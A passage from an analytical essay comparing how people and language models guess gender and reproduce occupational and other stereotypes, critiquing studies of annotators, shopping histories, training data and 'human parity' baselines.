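| Reported gender | 85.3% | 14.6% | 14.9% |
| Perceived gender | 83.4% | 20.9% | 12.6% |

The loss of accuracy is small, but the change in who gets misjudged is larger. The classifier trained on reported gender was about equally accurate for women and men. The annotators misjudged men more often than women by about 5 percentage points, and the classifier trained on their votes widened that gap to about 8. The paper gives the size of the test group as 11,196 but lists 6,851 men and 7,596 women, a total of 14,447, so the actual size is uncertain.

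As with the pronouns, a forced choice can exaggerate a tendency. If annotators mistake slightly more than half of the men who write in a certain way for women, the classifier may mislabel nearly all of them.

Human labels can distort other tasks in a similar way. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) used 1,001 descriptions of events, each written about an assigned emotion. The majority of five annotators got the emotion wrong for 23.4% of the men's texts and 18.2% of the women's. Automatic classifiers also did worse on men's texts, and the study suggests that they may have learned this from human labels. The classifiers' errors would have looked like agreement with people if the study had not had the writers' own reports.

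### Guessing from shopping histories

In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) asked five language models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ 32B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to say whether a buyer was male or female from a list of Amazon purchases. The purchases were made from 2018 to 2022 by 1,781 women and 1,668 men in the United States who had reported their gender and didn't share their accounts. The average history had 272 items. No people did the task, so the study compares the models' guesses with reported gender but not with human guesses.

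The paper reports F1 scores rather than accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "female" answers that are right, with recall, the share of women it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.666 to 0.698, which the paper calls moderate. The paper doesn't specify whether these scores are for women only or are averages of one F1 for women and one for men. A program that always answers "female" has a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 1, which gives it an F1 of 0.68 for women. If the models' scores are also for women only, the models may have learned almost nothing from the purchases. If the scores are averages, the models did much better than this program, which would average only 0.34.

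A second measure is also inconclusive. Luca and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare each model's mix of answers with the real mix of women and men. The values were around 0.1. If they were calculated with the printed formula and base-2 logarithms, about 85% of the answers would have named one gender. If they are instead the square root of the divergence, which some software returns, the split would be nearer 60 to 40.

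All the models linked some products with the wrong gender. In the real data, women were more likely than men to have bought vehicle lift kits, DVD players and accessories for powersport vehicles, but the models associated all three with men. The odds of having bought a lift kit were about ten times as high for women as for men. Medical supplies had mostly male buyers, but the models guessed "female" slightly more often.

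These examples are less reliable than they look, partly because they come from the extreme end of a long list of products, where chance has the most influence. Lift kits are also a rare purchase, and 21 female buyers and 2 male ones would be enough to produce such a ratio. QwQ's figure for lift kits appears without a minus sign, which would make it an exception. There also appears to be a copying error, because the four strongest male associations in the real data have exactly the same values, in the same order, as the four strongest in QwQ's guesses, although the products are different.

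Even a correct figure wouldn't show how a model associates lift kits with gender, because the model guesses from the whole list of purchases. A woman who buys a lift kit may also buy spark plugs and power tools, which could affect the guess.

Comparing whole lists of products is safer. Luca and colleagues listed the products associated with each gender in the real data and in a model's guesses, then divided the number of products on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.57 to 0.62 for men's products and 0.46 to 0.50 for women's, so the models' guesses matched the real data more closely for men.

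The models' explanations show some of the stereotypes in their guesses. Gemma misclassified one man as a woman partly because he had bought tooth whitener and skin-cleaning products, although 17.2% of the men in the data had bought such products. It classified books as neutral in one explanation and as evidence of a female buyer in another.

#### Telling the models to avoid stereotypes

When a second prompt told the models to be unbiased and not to rely on stereotypes, F1 fell by only 0.008 on average. The models refused or failed to answer in 2.2% to 7.1% of cases, which the researchers left out of the scores. Some of the products most strongly linked with Gemma's guesses became less stereotypical, such as socks for men and tea for women, but computer processors and video games were still linked with guesses of male.

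In the hospital study, by contrast, telling a Qwen model to ignore gender markers made it answer "uncertain" every time. The shopping prompt offered only "male" and "female", so a model that strictly followed the instruction had no obvious way to answer. The second prompt also dropped the request for an explanation, which may account for some of the change.

### Newer models and authors of known gender

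Large language models can guess an author's gender accurately. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) gave GPT-4 tweets by 1,900 authors from a 2018 competition, 100 per author, and it guessed 90.2% of the authors' genders correctly. The best competition entry, which had trained on 3,000 labelled authors, reached 82.2%. *Language Models Model Us* reports 86% for the older GPT-3.5 on another set of texts, where the baseline was 50.4%. GPT-4 scored higher than Flekova's annotators, who reached 85.8%, but it saw five times as many tweets per author as each annotator did, and the authors were different.

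When a text has fewer clues to its writer's gender, a model can give the same answer in most cases. In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether a woman or a man wrote each one-star review of a doctor, after removing reviews that mentioned family members or partners. With a plain prompt, it answered "woman" for 96% of the women's reviews and 90% of the men's, for an accuracy of 53%. When instructed to consider gender differences in emotional expression, it answered "woman" for 86% of the women's reviews and 62% of the men's, and accuracy rose to 62%.

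GPT-4o mistook men for women far more often than women for men. Flekova's annotators erred in the same direction, but the imbalance was much smaller. GPT-4o was more accurate when the prompt allowed it to use a stereotype, so a prompt that makes a model more neutral may also make it less accurate. The "true" answers are also guesses, because Dunivin and colleagues inferred the reviewers' gender from their first names.

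Accuracy also depends on whether abstentions count as errors. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o named a gender for about 4% to 13% of student essays, depending on the essay set, and was right for 86% to 96% of those. Counting each abstention as an error would put its accuracy below 13%.

A choice between "male" and "female" also guarantees a wrong answer for every non-binary author. Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023), in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, found that uClassify, a commercial tool with only those two answers, labelled more than 91% of non-binary authors' comments female. They also tested ChatGPT with "non-binary" as a third option:

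| Source of the comments | Men | Women | Non-binary authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 80.8% | 58.4% | 87.8% |
| Tumblr | 26.2% | 44.6% | 48.2% |

ChatGPT predicted gender better for men than for women on Reddit, but better for women on Tumblr. The labels may explain part of this difference. Tumblr users had stated their gender or pronouns in their profiles, whereas most Reddit labels came from the forum where the comment appeared. A comment about pronouns in a forum for non-binary people is easy to classify by its topic, whoever wrote it.

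Even when writers report their own gender, a classifier's accuracy on one platform doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. In *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) trained classifiers on blogs and on online conversations. The best one correctly predicted the gender of 79% of bloggers when trained on blogs, but 69% when trained on conversations. Accuracy on conversations fell from 64% when trained on conversations to 55% when trained on blogs. Errors were common on topics that mostly one gender wrote about.

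No study seems to have repeated Flekova's design with people and a current language model guessing the gender of the same authors. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) comes closest. It had GPT-4, experts and crowd workers guess whether a tweet's author was a Democrat or a Republican. GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual and than the crowd workers combined. All three leaned towards "Democrat", GPT-4 and the experts about equally and the crowd workers more strongly. GPT-4 and the experts may still have misjudged different tweets, which could be checked with the same overlap calculation as for Flekova's annotators and classifier.

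## What a shared pattern indicates

People and models often make similar guesses, as they did about manual workers and homemakers in the French hospital study. The models may have absorbed human stereotypes, but a match can also arise in at least four other ways, and more than one of these can apply in the same study.

### Five explanations and their tests

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
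|---|---|---|
| Models learned people's beliefs from text | Models repeat people's mistakes about the world | Use items on which beliefs and facts differ, or change the text and retrain |
| People and models both track real base rates | They agree where people are right and differ where people are wrong | Compare both with official figures |
| Developers trained the models on human labels | The match appears or grows with that training and depends on who did the labelling | Compare a model before and after the training, or train on two sets of labels |
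| The items still contain gender cues | The match weakens when the cues go | Reword the items |
| The answer format pushes both the same way | Both shift when the format changes | Ask about the same items in another format |

Beliefs and base rates are the hardest to separate. A model can learn real proportions only from text, which is also where it would pick up people's beliefs. The two also usually agree. Few occupations separate them as clearly as barbers do in the British data, where a model that guesses "male" repeats the human mistake and one that guesses "female" matches the figures.

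Base rates are an unlikely explanation for the shared pattern in some tasks. In the inkblot study, people and models both associated different answers with women and men, although women's and men's actual answers hardly differed.

Gender cues left in the text can make people and models agree even if they don't share a stereotype, because both read the same items. In the hospital study, neutralisation lowered the models' scores but left masculine labels such as "Veuf" (widower) in place. Retesting both people and models without those labels would show how much of their agreement the labels caused.

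### Stereotype ratings against employment figures

Most tests that compare beliefs with base rates use occupations. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person, and asked who was late. They wrote 15 such sentences, each pairing a job that people see as male with one they see as female. Swapping the jobs and the pronouns produced 60 versions, and each model answered every version three times.

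The models mostly matched the pronoun to the stereotype. Kotek and colleagues then compared how often the models chose each job with two benchmarks: older human ratings of how male or female the job seems, and US employment figures. They used Kendall's τ, which checks whether two lists put each pair of jobs in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

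For sentences with "he", τ was 0.67 with the human ratings and 0.50 with the employment figures. If there are no ties, about 83% of pairs were in the same order as in the ratings, and 75% as in the figures. For "she", the values were 0.49 and 0.46. Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models followed people's beliefs more closely than the facts.

Only the "he" result gives that conclusion much support. With only 30 jobs, τ has a standard error of about 0.13 when two lists are unrelated, so a difference of 0.03 means very little. The design also favoured the human ratings over the employment figures. The researchers chose the jobs by the human ratings and put a male-rated and a female-rated job in every sentence, so a model that always followed the stereotype would reproduce the split in the ratings.

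#### A study with the opposite result

In *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, Bas (2024) found that five OpenAI models' outputs were closer to employment figures than to human ratings. The models read sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and had to answer "male" or "female". Bas compared the probability of each answer with the human ratings, the employment figures and an even split.

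The comparison used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the model's probability of "female" and q is the benchmark's, then:

KL divergence = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The result is 0 when the two are identical and increases as they differ more. All five models diverged most from the even split. GPT-4o diverged from it 90% more than from the employment figures, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 320% more.

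The trouble is that KL divergence depends heavily on how confident a model is. Take an occupation in which 90% of workers are women and people estimate about 67%, as the line from Gygax and colleagues predicts. Here are two invented models that both lean towards "female":

| Model's probability of "female" | KL from employment figure (90%) | KL from people's estimate (67%) | KL from even split (50%) |
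|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

The confident model's answers are closest to the employment figure and furthest from the even split, which is the pattern Bas found. This would happen even if the model had learned only from human stereotypes, because extreme answers are closer to whichever benchmark is more extreme. A forced choice between two words may well encourage such answers. So the study can't show whether a model learned from stereotypes or from employment data.

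The benchmarks also covered different jobs, with 404 entries for human ratings and 316 for employment figures. Bas could have avoided this problem by using only the jobs that appear in both.

#### Ten models and 106 occupations

The story-writing study by Chen and colleagues compared model rankings with human ratings and employment figures for the same occupations. All ten models' rankings were closer to the human ratings than to the employment figures. The gap in τ was small for GPT-4o (0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the employment figures) and larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.64 and 0.54).

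These values allow a rough test of the base-rate explanation. If people and a model agreed only because both followed the real shares, then:

model–people correlation = model–figures correlation × people–figures correlation

For normally distributed values, a τ can be converted to an ordinary correlation with the formula sin(90° × τ). This gives Gemini 2.0 Flash a correlation of about 0.84 with the human ratings and 0.75 with the employment figures. In the British comparison, people's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the real shares. If the model had learned only from base rates, its correlation with the human ratings would be 0.75 × 0.85, or 0.64, well below the actual 0.84. If it had learned only from people's beliefs, its correlation with the employment figures would be 0.84 × 0.85, or 0.71, close to the actual 0.75.

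Repeating the calculation for the other nine models shows that all ten agree with people more than base rates would produce, by 0.14 to 0.23. The models seem to share some of people's mistakes, as the belief explanation predicts. But the 0.85 comes from a different set of jobs, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. Imprecise employment figures could also create extra agreement. For example, the official category "writers and authors" covers two jobs that people rated separately. But for imprecision to explain all of Gemini's extra agreement, people's ratings would have to follow the true shares almost perfectly.

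Kotek, Bas and Chen all took their human ratings from Kennison and Trofe's 2003 study, so any peculiarity in those ratings would affect all three comparisons.

### Ranking and overall level

In the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, women made up more than 80% of the main characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men did in five. On average, the share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the employment figures, depending on the model, and 19 to 35 points below the human ratings.

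Every model was closer to the employment figures in overall level but closer to the human ratings in ranking. A single score that mixed the two could support either conclusion. The result for level isn't evidence about what the models learned, because the human ratings lean more male on average than the employment figures do, and any model that writes too many women will therefore be further from the ratings.

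Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared the base version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with the versions after each of three further stages of training. Each version wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, and the prompts did not specify the people's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third.

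A change like this can transform the level without affecting the ranking. Here is what multiplying the odds by 3.14 does to three invented starting points:

| Occupation | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 2% | 6% |
| Engineer | 40% | 68% |
| Nurse | 95% | 98% |

Engineers go from mostly men to mostly women, yet the ranking stays the same. Both measures matter because the level alone might suggest that training had removed or even reversed the stereotype about engineers, and the ranking alone would not show the change.

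The actual results may be less regular than this, because the statistical model that Gadhia and colleagues used assumes the same change in odds for every occupation. Their separate figures for each occupation do show that carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. The steady rise from stage to stage is less certain, since the confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily. The base model also received a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first increase.

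The cause of the rise is unclear. In the first-stage data, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were linked with men. Copying those proportions wouldn't have produced so many female characters.

### Text as a common source

OLMo's developers publish its training text, so researchers can compare the text with the model's output. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for an earlier OLMo 7B and 220 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, and women were rarer in the text than in the US workforce. The base model's output closely followed the text but contained slightly fewer women. Further training brought the share of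 women closer to the workforce figures, but the stereotyped pattern remained.

Where the text and the base rates differed, the model's output followed the text, which is evidence that the model doesn't simply track base rates. It doesn't show that the text expresses people's beliefs. Writers may mention male doctors more often because they believe doctors are men, or because the doctors they write about are men.

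Training text and model output could also be correlated without one causing the other. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewriting History* by changing the text. They started from an early version of OLMo 2, took the next batch of training documents and found those that mentioned jobs for which the model showed a bias. They swapped the pronouns in these documents to go against the stereotype, then trained the model on the altered batch and, for comparison, on the original one.

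The experiment measured bias using sentences with two jobs and a pronoun, comparing the model's accuracy when the pronoun fitted the stereotype with its accuracy when it didn't. Training on the altered text reduced this gap in both model sizes tested, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. Training text therefore causes at least some of the bias, before any training on human ratings of replies. The experiment covered only a short stretch of early training, so it can't show how much of a finished model's bias comes from pronouns in its training text.

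#### Male associations beyond jobs

Text may also explain agreement on words that have nothing to do with jobs. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, studied about 103,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from abstract to concrete. They checked whether each term's internal representation in 12 language models was closer to words such as "he" and "man" or "she" and "woman". More abstract terms tended to be closer to the male words. Among words for communication, for example, "justify" and "vindicate" were at the male, abstract end, and "crying" and "whisper" at the female, concrete end.

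In all 12 models, abstract words tended to be more male-associated than concrete words, though the tendency was weak (the average correlation between maleness and concreteness was −0.17). Among roughly 11 million images from Google searches for the same words, 67% of the faces were male, and the male share was also slightly higher for abstract words.

The researchers then turned to the word associations that Abramski and colleagues had used. More abstract cue words led to more male associations in both people and models, with these average correlations:

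| Source of the associations | Correlation with concreteness |
|---|---|
| People | −0.18 |
| Llama 3 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.18 |
| Mistral | −0.14 |

Official figures can't easily explain this shared pattern, since nobody counts the men and women who "justify" things. A more natural explanation is a shared culture, which people absorb partly through text and models almost entirely through text. But Guilbeault and Desikan describe their evidence as correlational, and it can't show whether online text shapes people's associations or the reverse.

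The measurement is also somewhat circular, because the researchers used language models to score how male or female each association was, including those that people gave. If the scoring models had learned from text to treat abstract words as male, a person who answered an abstract cue with another abstract word would be scored as making a male association, even if they didn't think of the word as male.

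### Learning from human labels

A model trained on human labels can learn the labellers' stereotypes directly. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) studied this in programs that detect hate speech.

In one study, 857 American adults rated eight social groups, including women, immigrants and Muslims, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. They then decided which of 56 social media posts about these groups were hate speech. They labelled about 3% more posts about a group as hateful for each extra point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale. They also disagreed less with one another about groups they considered competent.

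The researchers then trained a classifier on a larger collection of posts that 18 trained annotators had labelled. The classifier made more mistakes about groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent, both by flagging harmless posts and by missing hateful ones. It wrongly flagged every harmless post containing the word "bisexual", but only 3% of those containing "Buddhist".

This is weaker evidence for learning from labels than the title suggests. Davani and colleagues estimated how warm or competent each group seems from word representations trained on Wikipedia, rather than measuring the 18 annotators' own stereotypes. The classifier was built on a language model that had already learned from text, so its stereotypes could have come from that text or from the labels. Its mistakes were also cases where it disagreed with the annotators' majority labels, so they can't be simple copies of those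 labels. More likely, annotators disagreed more about some groups, which made the labels for those groups less consistent and harder to learn.

A controlled test keeps the texts the same and changes only the labels. Flekova and colleagues did this, and their classifier trained on perceived gender reproduced the annotators' tendency to misjudge men's gender.

Labels can't fully explain the shared pattern for occupations, because Nadkarni and colleagues found and reduced stereotyped behaviour in a model trained only on text. Later training probably has more influence on the overall level, as the rise in female characters in OLMo 3 suggests.

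### Using a base rate and condemning it

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (September 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people from a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimated the probability that the man was the doctor. Both models favoured the man, with median answers of about 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. Participants then learned that the man, or in other versions the woman, had recently performed surgery, and gave a new estimate. They also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

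Bayes' rule gives the new estimate that follows from the other answers:

new odds of being the doctor = old odds × (share of doctors who operate ÷ share of nurses who operate)

People and models both came close to the rule. In a second experiment, they answered similar questions about a pilot and a flight attendant, then judged someone's claim that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did. They rated the claim from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. The paper calls this hypocrisy, because people and models had just used gender base rates themselves.

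The charge fits people better than models. In at least 99% of runs of the first experiment, the models answered that 0% of nurses perform surgery. Suppose that the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor at the start and that 30% of doctors operate:

| Share of nurses who operate | Man who operated is the doctor | Woman who operated is the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | 81% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

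If no nurses operate, a man and a woman who perform surgery must both be doctors, and the statement is wrong. The models' low accuracy ratings are therefore consistent with their own estimates. But if some nurses operate, the man is more likely than the woman to be a doctor, so anyone who believes some do shouldn't call the statement inaccurate. People did allow for some nurses who operate, which makes their answers harder to reconcile with each other.

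The experiment also shows how an answer format can produce agreement. When asked whether a man who had operated was less, equally or more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had, 93% of people and 100% of model runs chose "equally likely". A study with only this question would have found almost perfect agreement and hardly any sign of a stereotype. The preference for the man appeared in the questions answered with percentages. Those questions also described a different situation, in which nobody had yet operated, so a proper test of format would have to use the same situation for both formats.

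### Why matching answers don't show matching processes

A person and a model can both answer that the surgeon is almost certainly a doctor, even if the person treats surgery as strong evidence and the model treats it as absolute proof. Telling them apart requires changing the situation and checking whether their answers change in the same way.

In this experiment, people and models often responded differently to the same changes. When the statement was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers instead of doctors, people condemned it less, while the models remained just as harsh. The order of the questions also mattered more for the models. When Claude began by estimating the shares of doctors and nurses who operate, its final answer was 100% in all 210 runs, compared with a median of 95% when it made those estimates last. Order had a weaker effect on people's answers in the hospital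 task and none in the pilot task.

A model's explanation of its answer is not reliable evidence of why it gave that answer. Kotek and colleagues describe a model given a sentence in which a teaching assistant reminds a professor about something. The model linked "he" to the professor and "she" to the teaching assistant, and its explanation both times was that the pronoun refers to the closest noun. Only one of the two nouns can be the closest, so the pronoun's gender can explain both answers but the stated rule can't.

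A model's first answer also can't be relied on to show everything the model can work out. Only 5% of the four models' first answers mentioned that the sentences were ambiguous, but when the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the four mostly answered that it could. When the sentences included names, such as "Mary, the doctor", the models chose the right person 97% to 99% of the time, even if the job didn't fit the stereotype. They evidently used the stereotype when nothing else in the sentence showed who the pronoun referred to. Human readers might do the same, but none took part in the study.

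A model's internal representations give more direct evidence of how it predicts gender. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) measured how mentioning an occupation moves a name's internal representation along a line from "male" to "female", and how it changes the probability that the model answers "female". If the two change together across occupations, the internal shift may be part of how the model reaches its guess. To confirm this, researchers would need to alter the representation directly and check whether the guess changes as predicted.

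Researchers can't alter a person's associations in an equivalent way, but reading times can show when those associations affect reading, as in the experiment with the nurses at the station. Researchers could give a model the same sentences and measure how much less probable "men" is after "nurses" than after "musicians". If the words that slowed people down most were also the least probable for the model, across many jobs and after accounting for base rates, that would be better evidence of a similar process than matching guesses are. It still wouldn't be proof, because the same word could slow readers down and be improbable for the model for different reasons.

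## Why human judgement is a limited baseline for model bias

If a model guesses gender much as people do, it may seem good enough to use. Ngo and colleagues come close to this view in the hospital study. They believe that nobody can yet build an entirely unbiased model, so they recommend medical models whose neutrality is "at least on par with humans", even if those models are less capable. The argument behind this standard has three premises:

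1. People already make these judgements.
2. A model would replace those people or assist them.
3. A model that is no more biased than they are leaves matters no worse.

Comparing a model's bias with people's makes sense, because a hospital that rejects a model for a bias its own staff share, perhaps more strongly, hasn't protected any patients. But all three premises of this argument can fail, and "no more biased than people" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which people and which test.

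### Judgements that nobody made before

Doctors rarely need to guess a patient's gender from an occupation and a smoking habit, because the patient's file already includes it. Ngo and colleagues call their task artificial by design. The task can measure associations that could affect judgements doctors do make, such as diagnoses, but if that is its purpose, the human baseline should come from diagnoses too. A doctor may strongly associate manual work with men and still diagnose a female bricklayer correctly, because the doctor knows she is a woman. The model that suggested menstrual problems for a male patient had also been given the patient's gender, but its answer contradicted it. Equal scores on the guessing task therefore wouldn't show that doctors and models are equally safe with real patients.

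Sometimes a model's advice doesn't replace a human's. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, studied advice on negotiating a job offer, which chatbots can give cheaply to people who might never have hired a coach. For these people, the alternative may be no advice, so it hardly matters how biased coaches are. They might instead have asked a friend, who has stereotypes too, but then the right baseline is the friend's advice, which the study didn't measure.

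### Which people?

The nine annotators in the hospital study ranged from people who mostly avoided guessing to people who relied on stereotypes. Larger panels also disagree. In *Feels Feminine to Me*, Chen and colleagues found agreement of only 0.22 about how feminine or masculine texts seem. Agreement was still only 0.31 among the ratings annotators felt most confident about, so uncertainty explains little of the disagreement.

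The 5,100 ratings averaged 2.99 on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 5 (very masculine), which is almost exactly neutral, but only 28% of them were "neutral". When people disagree this much, a model can give almost any answer and still fall within the human range.

Women were more likely to rate a text as feminine, while men and non-binary people were more likely to rate it as masculine. This difference was small overall but larger when annotators felt confident. Annotator gender and the other known factors in the statistical model, such as the source of the text, explained 3% of the variance in ratings. Also accounting for differences between individual annotators and texts raised this to 28%. Balancing a panel for gender would therefore remove only a small part of the disagreement.

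Ten of the 130 annotators rated their texts again after six months. Agreement between their old and new ratings averaged 0.51, on a scale much like the one for agreement between people. Disagreement between annotators therefore seems to come partly from lasting differences between readers and partly from readers changing their minds. Ten volunteers are too few for a firm estimate, and those who came back may be more careful than the rest. Chen and colleagues also report that ratings shifted by only 0.20 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with agreement of 0.51 unless upward and downward shifts cancelled out.

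The instructions may have raised agreement between annotators, which was still low. After pilot participants found the task confusing, the researchers added optional examples of feminine and masculine features, such as a collaborative tone. Annotators who followed these examples would agree more than they would have without them.

#### Neutral to whom?

*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, October 2026) raises the same problem for the idea of a neutral reply. In its experiment, 1,060 American adults each held five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The model had hidden instructions on how masculine or feminine to seem, from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and participants rated it on the same scale. When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", participants gave an average rating of 2.73, slightly more masculine than the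 midpoint of 3.

Women rated these chats as more masculine than men did. The evidence is thin (p = 0.047), but women's ratings also leaned more masculine when the instruction was "slightly masculine" or "slightly feminine". If women and men perceive the same reply differently, no single style can be neutral to both, and the overall average depends on who takes part. The panel had 585 women and 450 men, so an equal split would have put the average a little closer to 3.

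The masculine lean could come from the models' wording or from what participants expected. Everyone knew they were chatting with an AI, and earlier research found that people tend to assume gender-neutral chatbots are male. Showing people the same replies but attributing them to a person would help separate these explanations. Fadaei and colleagues also warn that 2.73 isn't a baseline for how the models come across without any instruction about gender.

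Participants' explanations show how personal these ratings can be. One participant had a "very feminine" chat partner that knew about mixed martial arts. This made the participant think of a husband or brother and choose "slightly masculine". Another treated football as a masculine topic, but said she had watched a game the day before.

#### Professionals and old ratings

The parity argument concerns the people a model would replace or assist, but most of these studies tested students or online workers. The hospital study prompted the model to act as a French doctor but used college-age human raters. Doctors might be less biased because they have met many patients who don't fit the stereotype, or more biased because they have learned to work quickly from typical cases. No study seems to have given doctors and online workers the same gender prediction items, so the size and direction of any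 difference are unknown.

Old ratings cause a similar mismatch. Several studies of occupations still use human ratings from 2003, and a model that matches those ratings is as biased as people were 23 years ago. If stereotypes have weakened since then, that model is more biased than people are today.

### How the test changes the human figure

Measured human bias depends on how researchers test people, as well as on whom they test. Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, studied pronoun resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their 33 participants briefly saw a sentence such as "The developer talked to the cashier and invited him for a cup of coffee", and had to give the cashier's gender after the sentence disappeared. The bias score was their accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype minus their accuracy on those that go against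 one.

Some sentences followed a fixed template, and others came from real texts such as Wikipedia articles. The researchers also varied the time on screen, as a share of the time each participant normally needed. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| | Template, fits | Template, against | Real, fits | Real, against | Template gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
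| People, 75% of normal time | 89.8 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| People, 50% of normal time | 88.8 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| People, 25% of normal time | 78.7 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| SpanBERT | 86.5 | 73.4 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| s2e | 91.3 | 77.7 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 13.6 | 2.4 |

SpanBERT and s2e were far more biased than people on the template sentences but less biased on the real ones. A developer could therefore change whether a program passes the parity test by choosing different sentences. The two programs are specialised and date from 2020 and 2021, so their scores have little to do with current models.

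The programs' small gap on real sentences is also weak evidence of low bias, because they were right only about 60% of the time. A program that answered at random would have no gap and would appear less biased than people. Any claim that programs and people are equally biased should therefore include the accuracy figures.

Lior and Stanovsky conclude that people become more biased when they have less time, but the evidence for this is weak. If each of the three speeds had the same number of answers, each human gap comes from roughly 1,000 answers and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise from 5.0 to 6.9 could easily be chance.

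The difference between template and real sentences is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Participants may have learned the template and stopped needing stereotypes, as the researchers suggest. The real sentences that fit a stereotype may also have been easier. Unlike the template sentences, the real ones don't come in closely matched versions that would rule this out.

A second experiment measured reading times. Participants built each sentence by choosing the next word from two options, and the experiment treated it as bias when they took longer to choose a pronoun that went against the stereotype. This delay appeared only in the slowest fifth of responses on template sentences, and only in the slower half on real sentences. A researcher who discarded slow responses as inattentive could have found no human bias.

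The participants were also an unusually careful group. They had to score at least 85% on an untimed version before they could take part, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. These are sensible ways to get clean data, but a doctor at the end of a night shift hasn't been screened this way and doesn't get this feedback. A claim that a model is on par with humans should rest on a human test that resembles the conditions in which people would otherwise do the job.

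### Predicting people and treating them fairly

Whether a model should reproduce people's gender stereotypes depends on what the model is for. A psychologist who wants to know which nouns German readers picture as male needs a model that reproduces those readers' associations, but the same associations are a fault in a model that gives career advice.

Born and colleagues asked four models to advise job candidates who had the same qualifications and differed only in the gender conveyed by their names and pronouns. Across 80,000 queries, all four models advised men to ask for more money than women. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594. When ranking 25 things to negotiate for, the models gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation support higher priority for men.

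Separately, 500 American adults rated how strongly they associated each of the 25 items with the role of breadwinner or caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women, with a correlation of 0.71. That is a good result if the aim is to test whether models know traditional gender roles, but when models give advice, it means that a woman who has said nothing about children hears more about parental leave and less about shares.

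Candidates can tell a model what they want, so it doesn't need to infer this from their names. This weakens the defence that advice to seek flexible work will suit many women because more women than men may want it. Born and colleagues accept that the advice may suit some people. The lower salary targets are much harder to defend in this way.

Participants in this study said which role each item goes with, not what a woman should ask for, so their ratings aren't a human baseline for advice. A good coach may know that people link parental leave with women and still give male and female candidates the same advice. To claim parity between models and humans, one would need to know what coaches recommend, and no coaches took part.

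Chen and colleagues argue that there is no correct answer to how feminine a text should seem, and that researchers should separate this impression from the author's gender. For example, their annotators tended to perceive texts with more adverbs as more masculine, although earlier studies had found more adverbs in women's writing. A model that learned from these annotators could predict readers' impressions well and still misgender many of the writers.

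How closely a model should match people may also depend on smaller differences between tasks. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues, 2025) raises this question about language style. Adapting to the user's way of writing makes more sense in a personal email than in a legal text.

### The same error many times over

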